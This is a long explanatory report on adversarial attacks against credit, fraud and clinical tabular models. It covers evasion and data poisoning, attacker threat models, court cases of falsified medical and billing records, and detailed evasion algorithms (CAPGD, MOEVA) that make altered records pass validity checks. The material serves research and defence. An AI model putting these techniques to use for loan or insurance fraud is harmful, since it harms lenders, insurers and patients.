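# Adversarial attacks on tabular models in finance and healthcare: altered records, poisoned training data and the controls against them

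## What is a tabular model, and what does it mean to attack one?

A tabular model predicts from rows of named columns, such as income, loan term or blood pressure. Banks run these models on loan applications and card transactions, insurers on claims, and hospitals on patient records. An attacker can mislead one in two main ways. Evasion means altering a record submitted for a prediction so that an unchanged model gets it wrong. Poisoning means inserting, editing or relabelling rows in the training data so that the model's later predictions change. Neither requires breaking into the model, because a false value in its input or training data can be enough.

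### Two rows and the models that score them

Here are two invented rows, one from a bank and one from an intensive-care unit.

| Loan application | | Intensive-care record | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated income | 40,000 | Age | 67 |
| Loan amount | 12,000 | Heart rate | 112 |
| Term | 36 months | Systolic blood pressure | 88 |
| Open accounts | 6 | Blood lactate | 4.1 |
| Total accounts | 14 | On a ventilator | no |
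| **Label** | repaid or defaulted | **Label** | survived or died |
| **Score** | 0.17 | **Score** | 0.34 |
| **Threshold** | 0.20 | **Threshold** | 0.30 |
| **Decision** | approve | **Decision** | alert the doctor |

The first five lines are columns, which researchers also call features. The label is the outcome to be predicted, which isn't yet known when the model scores the row. The score is the model's estimate of the probability of the bad outcome. The threshold is the cut-off that the bank or hospital picks to turn the score into a decision. An attacker only has to move the score across the threshold, which takes a much smaller change in score for an applicant at 0.22 than for one at 0.70.

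Four families of model matter here. Logistic regression multiplies each column by a learned weight, adds the products to a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An extra 1,000 of income therefore shifts z by the same amount for every applicant. A decision tree applies a chain of tests, such as whether income is below 35,000, so its prediction jumps at each cutoff and stays flat in between. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common software packages for this. Neural networks for tables pass the columns through layers of weighted sums, and some use the transformer design from language models. A newer type, the tabular foundation model, predicts a new row from labelled example rows supplied with it.

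Decision-tree-based models seem to be the most widely used type in banking. The European Central Bank (ECB) reported in its supervision newsletter of November 2025 that they are the main type banks use for both credit scoring and fraud detection. The sample was small (Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* puts it at 13 banks), and the ECB warns against generalising from it. It also covers only banks, so it doesn't show which types of model hospitals use for clinical risk scores.

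### The life of a row

Follow the loan application from the moment someone types it in.

| Step | What happens to the loan row | Where an attack acts |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The applicant types an income of 40,000 | Evasion: a false value goes in before scoring |
| Storage | The bank saves the row in a database | Row insertion: someone adds invented past loans |
| Feature computation | Software divides loan by income and gets 0.30 | A false income spreads into every column computed from it |
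| Training | The bank fits a model to older rows with known outcomes | Poisoned rows change the model; a backdoor forms |
| Prediction | The model returns 0.17 and the bank approves | Evasion pays off; a trigger activates a backdoor |
| Outcome | Up to 36 months later, the bank records "repaid" or "defaulted" | Label flipping: someone changes the recorded outcome |
| Retraining | The row and its label join the data for the next model | Old false entries reach the new model |

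Label flipping is poisoning that changes only a row's recorded outcome. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a record carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker therefore has to act at two points on the path, first planting the trigger in training rows and then getting it into a later row at entry.

Evasion works the same day, while poisoning takes effect only after a training run. In the annex to its newsletter, the ECB notes that the banks it spoke to use no self-learning after deployment, so a poisoned row in their databases does nothing until they next retrain. One false record can also serve both attacks without anyone planning it. An applicant who overstates income today has committed evasion, and if the bank keeps the row for retraining, the false income becomes training data.

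People review the model's output at some of these steps. According to the annex, credit models support human decisions, except for some small retail loans that banks automate, and fraud models send investigators real-time alerts. Human review protects lending better than it protects fraud detection. A loan officer may look at an application whatever its score, but an investigator who works from alerts has no reason to open a transaction that raised none, so an attack that evades the fraud model also evades the investigator.

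### Who the attacker is

Whether a model is secure can't be judged without specifying the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

They sort goals into three kinds: violating integrity (the model produces predictions that suit the attacker), breaking availability (the model becomes useless to everybody) and compromising privacy. Privacy attacks extract information and leave the predictions alone, so they are a different subject. For a lender, the other two cover three quite different ambitions:

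- *One decision.* An applicant wants a single loan approved. Evasion will do, or targeted poisoning, which changes the prediction for a few chosen records.
- *A group.* A crooked broker wants a whole class of clients approved, say self-employed applicants in one region. Vassilev and colleagues call this subpopulation poisoning. On tabular data the attacker can do it by label flipping, and the number of poisoned rows it takes grows with the size of the group.
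- *General damage.* A saboteur wants the model to fail on everyone. Label flipping works here too, but it may take a large percentage of the training data. The share of training rows that the attacker controls is the poison rate.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data, the model's structure and its settings. Hardly any real fraudsters know this much, but researchers study the case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit records and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which features the system computes from the raw record. Vassilev and colleagues single out this assumption as important in finance and healthcare.

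Black-box attacks are often realistic, but they can assume a lot of access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe recent black-box methods as needing relatively few queries, typically fewer than 1,000. A program calling a cloud service can easily make that many, but someone who gets one yes or no per loan application can't realistically do so.

What the attacker can write to matters at least as much. The taxonomy lists six capabilities, three of which concern data: control of the records to be judged, which evasion needs; control of training rows, which poisoning needs; and control, or lack of it, over the labels on those rows. An attacker who controls training rows but not their labels is limited to a clean-label attack, in which every inserted row carries its correct label. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both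 training rows and the records to be judged. The other three capabilities are control of the model's parameters, control of the source code, and query access. In practice, customers, staff and data suppliers each have different capabilities.

### Why a table is not a picture

Most of the theory of evasion was developed for images, where the definition is simple. If a model classifies an image x correctly, an adversarial example is an altered image x′ that the model gets wrong, with the distance ‖x′ − x‖ no greater than a small number ε. This works because every pixel is a number on the same scale, usually 0 to 255. If every pixel changes only slightly, a person still sees the same object.

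*TabAttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tabular data by He, Ouyang and colleagues, opens with a loan record from German Credit, a public research dataset. The attack lengthens the loan from 24 months to 31.3, raises the amount from 2,384 to 4,606 Deutschmarks and lowers the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6. The prediction changes from "no default" to "default". The paper presents these changes as minor yet realistic, but the amount has nearly doubled, the term now ends partway through a month, and no applicant can become five years younger. A bigger, longer loan may well be riskier, in which case the model has not made a mistake.

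The example shows how hard it is to judge whether a change is "small" without a picture to look at. He et al. instead use four measurements: how far the row moved overall, how many columns changed, how unusual the new row is for the dataset, and how large each numerical change is compared with that column's normal spread. These are sensible things to measure, but they don't show whether a loan officer would find the altered row suspicious.

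*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field, describes what makes tabular data difficult to attack. Tables mix data types, so an income can rise by one euro, but a housing status can only jump between categories, such as from "rent" to "own". An attacker can alter only mutable features, meaning columns whose values they are able to change, and the meaning of some columns, such as date of birth or blood group, rules them out. Tables also have domain constraints, which are rules that every valid record obeys and that pixels don't have. For example, open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, and total debt must equal the sum of the separate debts. If an attacker changes one of these columns alone, a simple validation check may catch the contradiction.

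The review's best example against using distance to define an attack is employment status. Switching it from "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one column, yet it describes a different borrower, whom a lender may rightly refuse. Some researchers conclude that an edit should count as an attack only if the correct answer stays the same. The review also reports the opposite view, from Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, that the threat is real if the attacker gets what they wanted with a feasible record, even if the correct answer changes.

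Distinguishing the record from the facts resolves much of this dispute. An applicant who loses their job and reports it has changed the facts, so the model's prediction should change. But if an unemployed applicant writes "employed", their true risk stays the same, however large the edit looks in the table, because only the record has changed. For this kind of lie, the distance between the true and false records matters much less than whether the lie passes the checks and how difficult or expensive it is to tell.

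### What researchers have attacked so far

Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases in February and March 2025, followed citations in both directions, and found 53 papers that propose new attacks on tabular models. They use "adversarial attack" to mean evasion, so they did not count poisoning attacks.

| Field | Papers | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 24 | – |
| Cybersecurity | 19 | 29 |
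| Finance | 5 | 10 |
| Healthcare | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 5 | 19 |
| Total | 53 | 61 |

None of the 53 papers is mainly about healthcare, though some of the general-purpose ones use clinical data for testing. The most common clinical dataset, used in four papers, is a 109-column set of intensive-care records from a 2020 data-science competition. Finance is somewhat better represented, with five papers using loans from the lending platform Lending Club, whose original data has 151 columns. Still, much of what researchers know about attacking tabular models comes from data on network traffic and phishing websites, and it is not obvious how much of that applies to a mortgage application.

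The 53 papers contain 61 distinct attacks, of which 32 are black-box, 23 white-box and 6 gray-box. All of the papers measure whether the attack fools the model, but far fewer test whether it would work against a real institution. In 44 papers the altered records satisfy at least some validity rules, but only 28 papers enforce rules between columns, and only 19 test against any defence. More than half of the datasets appear in a single paper, so the attacks are hard to compare. Only one study, on credit scoring, measured success by the money the bank lost.

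The benchmark by He et al. also leaves out the tree-based models that the ECB found in banks. It tests five white-box attacks on logistic regression, a basic neural network and two transformers. All five attacks need a smooth model because they use its slope to decide which way to change each column. A tree's output changes in steps and is flat between them, so it has no slope for the attacks to follow.

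### Counting success

Research on these attacks often reports AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three borrowers who later defaulted, the positive cases, had scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four who repaid had 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The defaulter at 0.9 outranks all four repayers, the one at 0.6 outranks three, and the one at 0.3 outranks two, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

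Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be misleading when fraud is rare. If 100 of 100,000 card transactions are fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud. A useful model might catch 80 of the frauds and raise 400 false alarms, yet its accuracy would be lower, at 99.58%. The model that approves everything gives every transaction the same score, so its AUC is only 0.5.

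The second number is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the prediction the attacker wants. This rate depends on what a study counts as an attempt. Suppose a model catches 80 of 100 fraudulent transactions, and fraudsters then alter those 80 so that 40 get through. The success rate is 40/80, or 50%, while accuracy falls from 99.58% to 99.54%. A study that counts all 100 frauds as attempts, including the 20 that the model already missed, would report a success rate of 60% for the same attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that robust accuracy, the share of altered records that the model still gets right, equals one minus the attack success rate only when the attacker starts from records that the model had classified correctly.

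AUC can also miss an attack that changes the score of a single record. With 100 frauds in the data, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUC by only 0.01. Vassilev and colleagues say that standard performance metrics, including AUC, usually reveal poisoning aimed at general damage because it lowers them by a large amount. An attack by an applicant who wanted one loan approved would barely change these metrics.

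## Who can put false entries into credit and clinical records, and has anyone done it?

Almost everyone who writes to a credit or clinical record has permission to do so, so making a false entry rarely requires hacking. Juries have convicted people of putting false rows into insurance claims and drug-trial data, and a German court found that invented dialysis sessions moved patients up the waiting list for a liver. But nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that a credit or clinical model in use was poisoned.

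### Who writes each field

Practice varies between lenders, but a credit file usually has four kinds of author.

| Who writes | Typical fields | Gain from a false entry | Usual check | When the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Income, job, purpose of the loan | Approval or a lower rate | Payslips or bank statements for income; little for purpose | At default, or never |
| Broker | The same fields, for the applicant | Commission on each completed loan | The same documents, which the broker may have supplied | After several of the broker's loans go bad |
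| Firm reporting to a credit bureau | Balances, late payments, age of accounts | Usually none, though a crooked firm can sell invented accounts | Format and identity match | When a borrower disputes the file or a lender loses money |
| Bank staff | Overrides, recorded outcomes | Bonuses, bribes, hidden losses | Internal audit | At an audit, if the auditor picks that file |

An applicant with an accomplice at a reporting firm can alter bureau data. Researchers often assume applicants can't, which is reasonable for one person acting alone. In synthetic identity fraud, the fraudster combines real and invented details to create a fictitious borrower, then builds up a credit history for that borrower, sometimes with false accounts. The fraudster may also repay some small real loans on time before taking a large one and disappearing. Those early loans enter the training data correctly labelled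 "repaid".

Clinical records have more authors, and most of them are busy with something other than data quality.

| Who writes | Typical fields | Gain from a false entry | Usual check | When the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Symptoms, smoking, medical history | A prescription, sick leave, cheaper insurance | The clinician's judgement | At a later visit, or never |
| Clinician | Diagnoses, treatments, urgency | Better care for a patient, or more income | Little at entry | When a colleague or inspector notices |
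| Billing coder | Diagnosis and procedure codes | Higher payments to the employer | The insurer's automated checks, some audits | Months or years later |
| Device | Heart rate, blood pressure | None, but a wrong setting has the same effect as a false entry | Calibration, range alarms | Quickly, if someone is watching the patient |
| Laboratory | Test results | Payment for each test | Quality control on the instruments | When a result doesn't fit the patient, or a bill doesn't fit the doctor's orders |

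Many of these checks test whether a value is well formed, which is much easier than testing whether it is true. A calibrated instrument measures a blood sample correctly, but it can't show whose blood it was. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists workers who could poison a medical model through their normal duties, including radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators.

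The obvious motive for putting false entries into clinical records is money. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) describe a conflict in American medicine, where doctors and hospitals try to maximise what insurers pay and insurers try to minimise it. One result is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the doctor performed. Insurers have a similar incentive in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance for older people. The government pays them more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses, so an extra diagnosis code can raise the insurer's payment even if the member receives no extra care.

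A doctor might also falsify a record to help a patient. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid that the insurer's risk model would reject. The doctor adds a pattern of billing codes or phrases that guarantees approval. This is an evasion attack, even though the doctor is acting conscientiously and may be right that the model is wrong.

### Improvement, gaming and falsification

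A borrower who is just short of approval because of a large credit-card balance could respond in three ways. Paying off the debt for good would be honest improvement, because it makes them a safer borrower. Paying it the day before the card company reports to the bureau and borrowing it back the day after would be gaming, because the record looks better while their risk stays the same. Inventing a higher income would be falsification, and it is the only one of the three that puts a false value in the record.

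*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) defines gaming as behaviour that breaks no rule but gives someone an unintended advantage. Its example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents can then fill the attic with books nobody reads.

They model this as a game with two players. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Contestant has a true record x and may change it to y at a cost c(x, y), so Contestant picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Going from rejected to accepted is worth 1 − (−1) = 2, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of people whose classification after these changes is correct for their original record.

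Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone earning more than 40,000, acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant, and each extra 1,000 of apparent income costs the applicant 0.25. Applicants will raise their apparent income by any amount below 8,000 to be accepted. If the lender sets the cutoff at 40,000, everyone earning more than 32,000 gets in. If it raises the cutoff to 48,000, only those earning more than 40,000 get in, as the lender intended.

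This works only if everyone exaggerates. The lender now rejects an applicant who truthfully reports earning 45,000 but lends to one who earns 41,000 and claims 48,000. Checking documents is fairer. If a payslip check doubles the cost of each false 1,000 to 0.50, applicants can overstate their income by less than 4,000, and the lender can lower the cutoff to 44,000.

The model covers falsification as well as gaming, since c can include the risk of getting caught. It handles honest improvement badly, because Jury judges everyone by their original record and ignores it when a borrower really pays off a debt. Jury also has to know roughly what each change costs. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a good classifier for some types of cost, but proved that in general even getting close to the best one is computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam reviews from a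 Brazilian social network, not on loans, and it beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming and a rough guess at the costs.

Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

The line between gaming and falsification isn't always clear. Finlayson and colleagues found advice on the website of the Endocrine Society, an American medical association, about patients with both obesity and metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar. Insurers tend to refuse claims that include codes for both, so the society recommended leaving out the code for metabolic syndrome and billing for the separate conditions instead. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has left out a true diagnosis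 to avoid a refusal.

### Why the training data are exposed

If a bank waits 12 months before it labels a loan "repaid" or "defaulted", a broker who invents incomes can send in false applications for a year before the bank sees the first outcomes. Even then, a few defaults look like bad luck rather than fraud.

The bank also learns outcomes only for the loans it approves, which can give a few false rows a large influence. Suppose 1,000 self-employed people apply and the bank approves 50, of whom 10 are a broker's accomplices who repay on purpose. The accomplices are 1% of the applicants but 20% of the rows with a known outcome. If 8 of the 40 genuine borrowers default, the accomplices lower the group's default rate in the training data from 20% to 16%. If poisoned rows instead lead the bank to reject the whole group, the attack could be harder to undo, because there would be no new repayments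 to show the mistake.

Diagnosis labels in medical data may be unreliable because hospitals write diagnosis codes to get paid, and developers later reuse those codes to teach a model who had which disease. If many doctors followed the Endocrine Society's advice, their claims would show few patients with both obesity and metabolic syndrome, although the two often occur together. A model trained on those claims would get this wrong without any attack. A deliberately removed code is also hard to distinguish from a normal billing habit.

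Pooling data makes false rows harder to trace. A company that buys records from 50 hospitals without names attached can't ask a patient about a strange entry, as the patient's own hospital could. Some hospitals avoid sharing records by using federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. This protects privacy, but Abtahi and colleagues point out that it obscures which hospital a poisoned update came from.

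Regular retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to add rows. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which a group of fake patients book real appointments and recite scripted histories. An AI note-taker writes the histories into the health record, and other models later train on them. The researchers estimate that the attack would cost $50,000 to $200,000, but they give the scenario low confidence and say it has no precedent.

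Gaming also affects retraining, because a published rule changes the behaviour that the next model learns from. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as one case of a wider problem, in which predictions change the data they are meant to predict. If a lender retrains on inflated incomes, income may predict repayment less well than before, even if nobody meant to damage the model.

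Abtahi and colleagues also argue that large datasets offer little protection, because attackers in earlier studies needed only 100 to 500 poisoned samples whatever the size of the training set. Those studies mostly attacked image and language models, so the figure is a poor guide to how many a credit model built from decision trees would take.

### Manipulations that reached a court

The best-documented case is the German transplant scandal, which broke in 2012. Eurotransplant, the foundation that allocates donor organs in eight European countries, ranked most liver patients by their MELD score. A fixed formula calculates this score from three blood values (bilirubin, creatinine and INR, a measure of clotting) to estimate the patient's risk of dying within three months. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2017), a score of 6 means a 1% risk and a score of 40 a 98% risk.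 If a patient had received dialysis twice in the week before the creatinine test, the rules replaced the measured creatinine with the maximum of 4.0.

The usual MELD formula is 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43. A hypothetical patient with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.0 scores 15. If someone falsely reports two dialysis sessions, the creatinine is set to 4.0 and the score rises to 28, without anyone having to forge a blood value.

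The trial court found that the head of transplant surgery at Göttingen had caused false dialysis reports for six patients in 2010 and 2011, which moved them up the liver waiting list. A formula used the reported data to rank patients, and Eurotransplant had to follow the ranking even if it knew that someone lower down needed the liver more urgently.

The court found that he had made false entries but acquitted him of attempted manslaughter, and the BGH upheld the acquittal. The judges accepted that he had trusted that the first patient he pushed down the list would get another liver in time. Prosecutors had alleged that he did it for money, as The Local reported in *Doctor acquitted in organ donation scandal* (2015), but the court found no sign of improper payments. The state of Lower Saxony had to compensate him for his time in custody, and a judge set the sum at about €1.2 million, according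 to DW's *Doctor acquitted in transplant scandal gets €1 million* (2019).

Göttingen wasn't the only hospital involved. *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, by the German bioethics centre DRZE, lists four centres where inspectors found clear signs of systematic and deliberate misstatements. New Matilda's *German Organ Racket Busted*, a secondhand account of German press reports, says investigators saw the scale of the falsification from urea levels, which were normal in many patients with supposed kidney problems but should have been high. Urea wasn't part of the MELD formula, which may be why nobody had falsified it.

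In Houston, prosecutors allege almost the reverse, that a transplant surgeon's false entries prevented patients from receiving liver offers. A grand jury indicted him in January 2026 on five counts of making false statements. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas says in *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records* (2026) that the patients stayed on the waiting list and did not know they couldn't receive an offer. Three of the five patients died, according to CBS News' *Renowned Houston surgeon allegedly faked records to block patients' liver transplants*. According to the indictment, one of them could not receive any offer for about 149 days.

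Law & Crime's *Doctor blocked patients from organ transplants by 'manipulating' donor criteria* repeats an example that The New York Times published in 2024, of a patient listed as accepting a liver only from a 300-pound toddler. No real donor fits that description, so a matching rule would exclude every donor, while relatives and colleagues would still see the patient on the list. If the allegations are true, the entries distorted the rule's results and misled the people relying on it. A basic check on donor age and weight could have caught this entry.

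The surgeon's lawyer told reporters that everything the surgeon did was lawful and in good faith. ABC13 reported in *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records* (2026) that the surgeon, in a motion to dismiss the case, said he had changed the criteria to help his patients. Federal inspection documents record him admitting to "shortcuts" in the transplant database, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Memorial Hermann transplant leader charged with falsifying records*. The dispute therefore seems to be less about whether he changed the entries than about whether they were false statements and why he made them. Parker, Saavedra and Martinez (2026) reported in *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* that he was due back in court in August 2026, and there is no sign of a verdict. The national transplant network declared the hospital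 a member not in good standing in February 2025.

Billing fraud produces many more false rows. In November 2026 a Minnesota jury convicted the two people behind a neurofeedback company that took over $15 million from insurers, as FOX 9 reported in *Eden Prairie couple guilty in $15M Medicare fraud case*. Prosecutors said the company billed for services that never happened, and that on 586 days it falsely billed for more than 24 hours with patients. A month earlier, a Maryland jury convicted a laboratory owner who had billed Medicare $18.7 million for respiratory tests that no doctor had ordered. According to STL.News' *Maryland Man Convicted in $18.7M Medicare Fraud* (2026), some of the supposed patients were already dead, and Medicare paid more than $7.2 million.

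A single bill in either scheme could look normal. The fraud becomes visible when someone adds up the hours billed in a day or compares the claim with a death record, so a model that scores each claim separately could easily miss it. The bills got through the insurers' payment process, but it isn't clear whether that process included a learned fraud model.

In another case from November 2026, a jury convicted a Florida doctor and several of his staff of falsifying clinical-trial data (Weaver, *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials*, 2026). According to Jane's post on a news aggregator, *Florida doctor and three clinical research coordinators convicted*, the staff used real identity documents to enroll people who never took part, then paid others to take the asthma tests and recorded the results under the enrolled people's names. The false records misled people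 at the drug company. If this account is right, the measurements came from real people, so checking for implausible values would probably have found nothing.

### Has anyone poisoned a model in use?

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care, although cruder manipulation was extremely common. Finlayson told Axios, in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), that existing billing manipulation could count as "proto-adversarial attacks". In 2026, Abtahi and colleagues still describe their eight poisoning scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. Karolinska Institutet's interview with Abtahi, *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), makes the same point. Neither article is a systematic search of incident reports, and neither covers lending.

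The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that poisoning doesn't happen. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months and could take years, but they didn't measure this. A poisoned model's mistakes can look like ordinary bias or a change in the patient population. A bank that found poisoned rows might delete them without telling anyone, and a prosecutor can convict someone of billing fraud without checking whether a model later trained on the bills.

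Suppose ten poisonings had taken place and each had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing about none would be 0.95^10, or about 60%, compared with 100% if there had been no poisonings. Hearing of none is therefore only weak evidence that none took place.

It is equally weak evidence of a hidden problem, because poisoning would poorly serve most of the motives in these cases. The surgeon in Göttingen could raise a patient's score within days by reporting two dialysis sessions. Even if Eurotransplant had used a learned model, corrupting its training data would have taken much longer, and he couldn't have been sure that his own patient would benefit.

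## How is one record altered so that a credit or fraud model misjudges it?

To evade a credit or fraud model, an attacker has to alter a record so that it flips the model's decision but still passes as valid. Researchers treat finding such a record as an optimisation problem. Some search programs use the model's gradient to choose changes, while others try many variants and keep the promising ones. Both search only within the rules they are given, so the result depends heavily on how well those rules describe what a real applicant or fraudster can do.

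### The problem in symbols

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, set out the problem for tables. In slightly adapted notation:

- x is the original record, a list of column values, and x′ is the altered record.
- h(x) is the model's score and t is the threshold. The decision H(x) is 1 ("refuse") if h(x) ≥ t, and 0 ("approve") otherwise.
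- d(x, x′) is the size of the change, and ε is the budget, the largest change the attacker may make.
- M is the set of mutable features.
- Ω is the set of domain constraints.

The attacker looks for an x′ that meets four conditions:

1. H(x′) ≠ H(x), so the decision changes.
2. d(x, x′) ≤ ε, so the change stays within budget.
3. x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every column i outside M, so immutable columns keep their values.
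4. x′ satisfies every rule in Ω.

Their version of the Lending Club data has 47 columns. They treat the 19 that the platform controls as immutable, and they found 10 rules that link columns to each other. One is the formula for the monthly instalment I on a loan of amount L, at a monthly interest rate R, over T months:

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.01^36 / (1.01^36 − 1), or 332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to 8,000 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the record is invalid, because the correct instalment is now 265.71. A check that recomputes the instalment will reject the record.

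Simonetto and colleagues convert each rule for a valid record into a penalty, which is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows as the record moves further from it. A search program can use the penalty to measure whether it is getting closer to a valid record, which it couldn't do with only a pass-or-fail result.

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a must equal b | The gap between a and b | Instalment of 332.14 instead of 265.71: 66.43 |
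| a must not exceed b | a − b if positive, otherwise 0 | 16 open accounts out of 14 in total: 2 |
| a must be one of several values | The gap to the nearest one | Term of 40 months when only 36 and 60 exist: 4 |
| Two rules must both hold | The sum of their penalties | The last two errors together: 6 |
| Either of two rules must hold | The smaller penalty | One rule broken by 2, the other by 5: 2 |

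### Following the slope

The standard gradient attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), comes from research on images. The gradient measures how quickly the model's error grows as each column changes. PGD moves every column the attacker can change a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls the record back if it has exceeded the allowed amount of change, and repeats.

A toy logistic regression shows the problem with altering a single field in a tabular record. It uses z = −2.4 + 0.05 × (amount in thousands) + 0.2 × (instalment in hundreds) and refuses loans that score above 0.20. The 10,000 loan, with its instalment of 332.14, scores 0.225 and is refused. Lowering only the instalment to 250 reduces the score to 0.198, so the model approves the loan. But the record no longer satisfies the instalment formula, and restoring the instalment to 332.14 returns the score to 0.225.

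Simonetto and colleagues encountered this problem when they let PGD finish and then used a mathematical solver to find the nearest valid record. Either the corrected record no longer fooled the model, or the solver found no valid record within the budget. So they built the rules into the search itself. Their attack, C-PGD, maximises the model's error minus the sum of the penalties for broken rules, so a step that breaks a rule scores lower.

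C-PGD still struggled, partly because its step size shrank on a fixed schedule whether or not the attack was making progress. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, replaced it with CAPGD, which works like this:

1. Start once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case every small change near the original leads to an invalid record.
2. Compute the gradient of the error minus the penalties.
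3. Propose a step along that gradient. The actual move is 0.75 of the proposed move plus 0.25 of the previous one, a technique known as momentum.
4. Repair the record. Where a rule says that a column equals a formula, set the column to the formula's value.
5. At certain checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps improved the result, or if the best result has stopped improving.
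6. After ten rounds, return the best record found.

Suppose a step in the toy model lowers both the amount and the instalment, taking the amount to 8,500. The repair sets the instalment to 282.32, and the score is 0.196. The model approves, and the record obeys the formula. But this is hardly a deception, since the applicant has asked for a smaller loan and will get one. The four conditions don't separate lies from different requests, so whoever chooses the mutable features has to make that distinction.

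The repair step fixes equations but not other relationships, so correcting one column can break a rule elsewhere. When a dataset has many rules, their penalties can also pull the search in conflicting directions. Simonetto and colleagues blame these conflicts for C-PGD's complete failure on a network-traffic dataset with 360 rules.

Chernikova and Oprea's *FENCE* (2019) is an attack on models whose columns depend on each other, often because software computed them from the same raw data. According to Simonetto and colleagues, each round of the attack picks the column with the steepest gradient and adjusts it together with the columns tied to it until the group is valid. In a loan record, the amount and the instalment would be adjusted together.

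*Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, 2025) introduced TCGE, an add-on for attacks that have no built-in rules for what makes a record valid. It applies as much of the attack's change as the rules permit. For example, if an attack would raise open accounts from 6 to 20 for someone with 14 accounts in total, this principle would stop the increase at 14. The guarantee of validity covers only the rules that someone has written down, so an auditor might still find it odd that all 14 accounts are open.

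### Breeding better records

MOEVA, the second attack from Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, is a genetic algorithm that needs no gradient. It improves a population of candidate records over many generations, aiming to minimise the model's score for the bad outcome, the distance from the original record and the total penalty at once.

The first generation consists of copies of the original, which is a useful place to start because the original is already valid. MOEVA then creates children by combining column values from two parents, and randomly changes some of the mutable columns. Finally it decides which records survive. Suppose it has these three candidates:

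| Candidate | Score | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 2 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0 |

A is better than C on score and distance and equal on penalty, so C ranks lower and is likely to be dropped. Neither A nor B is better than the other on all three measures. B already fools a model with a threshold of 0.20 but breaks a rule, while A is valid but refused. MOEVA keeps both because combining them might produce a record that is valid and approved.

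Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy found that MOEVA did worse after 1,000 generations than after 100 on one neural network trained on Lending Club data. They concluded that the search had discarded altered records that already worked to make room for others that balanced its objectives differently. A population ten times larger solved the problem but took 3.4 times as long.

MOEVA needs the model's numerical score for every candidate record, but not access to the model's internals. In published experiments it ran for 100 generations with 100 children each, or about 10,000 scores to alter one record. A bank testing its own model can easily provide that many, but a loan applicant can't get them. An outsider would more realistically build a substitute model, run the search on that, and submit only the final record, hoping that the bank's model makes the same mistake.

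The combined attack, CAA, first runs CAPGD on every record, then runs MOEVA only on those where CAPGD failed. An attack succeeds only if the altered record gets the wrong decision, obeys the rules and stays within the budget. Combining the two makes sense because they succeed on partly different records and CAPGD is much faster. On one of the Lending Club models, CAPGD took 4 seconds, MOEVA 68 and CAA 23.

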